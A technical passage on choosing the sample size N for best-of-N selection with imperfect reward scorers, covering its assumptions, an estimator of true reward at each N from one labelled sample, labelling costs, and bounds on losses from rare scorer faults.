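With graded rewards, coverage depends on a comparator whose probabilities are usually unknown. A comparator that picks at random from the best 1/M of answers avoids this problem. Without ties, its coverage is M by definition, though we still don't know how good those answers are. It is doubtful that other comparators have the small uniform coverage that gives best-of-N its better guarantee. Sriraman and Block consider it unlikely for reasonable comparators with non-binary rewards, because answers are getting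 longer. Huang and colleagues expect uniform coverage to be much larger than average coverage even in mathematics, once graders assess the proof as well as the final result.

### Bounded rewards, independent draws and a single N

Pass-or-fail rewards and ratings from 1 to 10 are bounded. Reward models often produce scores without fixed limits, but this doesn't affect best-of-N because it uses only the order of the scores. Boundedness matters more for the true reward. If most answers are worth between 0 and 1 but a rare harmful one is worth −1,000, adding 1,000 to make all rewards nonnegative gives an R_max of 1,001. A regret of a tenth of R_max is then a loss of about 100.

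*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also assumes that every prompt has an answer with proxy score R_max, and calls this trivial because a language model can produce only finitely many answers. A finite set of answers guarantees that each prompt has a highest score, but not that this score is the same for all prompts.

Samples are independent when each comes from a separate run of the same model with fresh random numbers and fixed settings. Showing the model its earlier answers, or removing near-duplicates before selection, breaks independence. Reusing a stored pool of answers can also make repeated experiments overlap. Huang and colleagues drew 50 subsets from about 20,000 answers per prompt. At N = 8,192, any two subsets of distinct answers share about 41% of their members, so the 50 runs are far from independent tests for rare faults.

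The assumption that fails most clearly in practice is that one N suits all prompts. Suppose that on half of the prompts, 5% of answers are correct and the scorer is perfect. On the other half, 98% are correct, but the wrong 2% outscore them. Average accuracy is then

½·(1 − 0.95^N) + ½·0.98^N.

The best single N is 30, which gives 67% accuracy. Using a large N on the first half and N = 1 on the second would give 99%.

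*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew. The experiment was small. It used a 270-million-parameter model, film reviews and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the safe N for each prompt. A practical compromise is to choose N separately for broad groups of prompts, such as code, mathematics and conversation.

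### A procedure for choosing N

One labelled sample is enough to estimate true reward at every N up to the size of the sample:

1. Take a set of typical prompts, draw K answers to each with the settings intended for real use, and score them all.
2. Obtain true rewards for the highest-scoring answers to each prompt and for a random selection of the others.
3. Estimate the expected true reward of best-of-N for every N from 1 to K.
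4. Choose N on half of the prompts, stopping before the estimate declines, and check the choice on the other half.

Step 3 needs no further draws. Number the K answers to a prompt from the highest score to the lowest. If we pick N of them at random, the answer with rank j wins when it is picked and the other N − 1 all come from the K − j answers below it. The probability of this is

w_j = (K − j choose N − 1)/(K choose N),

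and the estimate is the sum of w_j times the true reward of answer j. It is correct on average for any kind of scoring error, because a random subset of independent draws is itself a set of independent draws. For tied scores, we replace each true reward with the average over the tied group, as Gui, Shao and colleagues do.

For example, suppose six answers, from highest to lowest score, are wrong, right, right, right, wrong and wrong. The estimated accuracy is 50% at N = 1, 60% at N = 2, 50% at N = 3, 33% at N = 4, 17% at N = 5 and 0% at N = 6. A real estimate averages the accuracy at each N over many prompts.

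If the estimates for several values of N are within the noise of the highest one, the smallest of those values is the best choice, since it uses the least compute and relies least on extreme scores. Looking at the whole curve is safer than stopping at the first dip, because true reward can fall and rise again.

*Whether or Where?* tests a simpler rule on the pools of 32. The rule limits N only if the four highest-scoring answers are worse on average than a random answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues choose the limit on one half of a task and evaluate it on the other. The rule predicted well where a limit would help, but ordinary rank accuracy did about as well. The rule also misses milder declines. For example, if 50% of all answers are correct, but 90% are correct at the 95th percentile of scores and 60% at the very top, a large N does harm, yet the rule does not limit it because the top answers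 still beat the average.

### What the labels cost

With K = 1,000, the 30 highest-scoring answers carry 96% of the weight in the estimate at N = 100 but only 26% at N = 10, so step 2 includes lower-ranked answers too. Suppose we label the top 30 and a random 20 of the other 970 for each of 200 prompts. Each of those 20 represents 48.5 answers, so we multiply its contribution by 48.5. For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard error from labelling only some of the lower-ranked answers is then below three percentage points at every N. The random choice of prompts adds more error, but much of it cancels when we compare values of N on the same prompts.

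This takes 200,000 generated and scored answers and 10,000 labels. At two minutes per label, human judges would need about 330 hours. If N will never exceed 16, K = 64 is enough, and the top 10 answers determine 96% of the estimate at N = 16. Where a test suite or an answer key provides the true reward, we can label every answer. Labeling with a stronger reward model, as Khalaf and colleagues suggest, also takes little effort, but the procedure then finds the best N for that model rather than for the true reward.

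The labels on the top-scoring answers would also reveal scorer A's fault. It would affect about 20 of the 200,000 answers, nearly all of them at the top of their lists.

### The blind spot

Faults that never appear in the sample stay invisible. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage they can do. If two scorers differ only in the quality of their top-scoring share δ of answers, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their expected true rewards under best-of-N differ by at most

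1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ N·δ.

A fault that affects one answer in a million causes a loss of at most 0.0001 at N = 100 but can ruin selection at N = 1,000,000. Suppose a fault would always put an answer at the top of the ranking. If none of the labelled or top-ranked answers has it, we can bound its rate using the total number of answers generated. With 200,000 answers and no such fault, its rate is below 0.0015% with 95% confidence, so the hidden loss is at most 0.0015 at N = 100 and 0.015 at N = 1,000.

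This calculation assumes that the fault is equally common on all prompts. If it is specific to one prompt, only that prompt's 1,000 answers count, and the limit at N = 100 rises to 0.3. If it affects only one prompt in 500, a sample of 200 prompts has a 67% chance of including none of the affected prompts. The limit also grows with the harm an answer can do, so a hidden loss of 0.0015 becomes 1.5 if the faulty answers are worth −1,000 instead of 0.

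A sample of K answers cannot justify an N larger than K, even if the estimated curve is still rising at K. In one simulation, Gui, Shao and colleagues drew the score errors from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal but has a heavy tail. With such errors, true reward must eventually return to the average of all answers as N grows, but it was still rising at N = 512, where the simulation ended.
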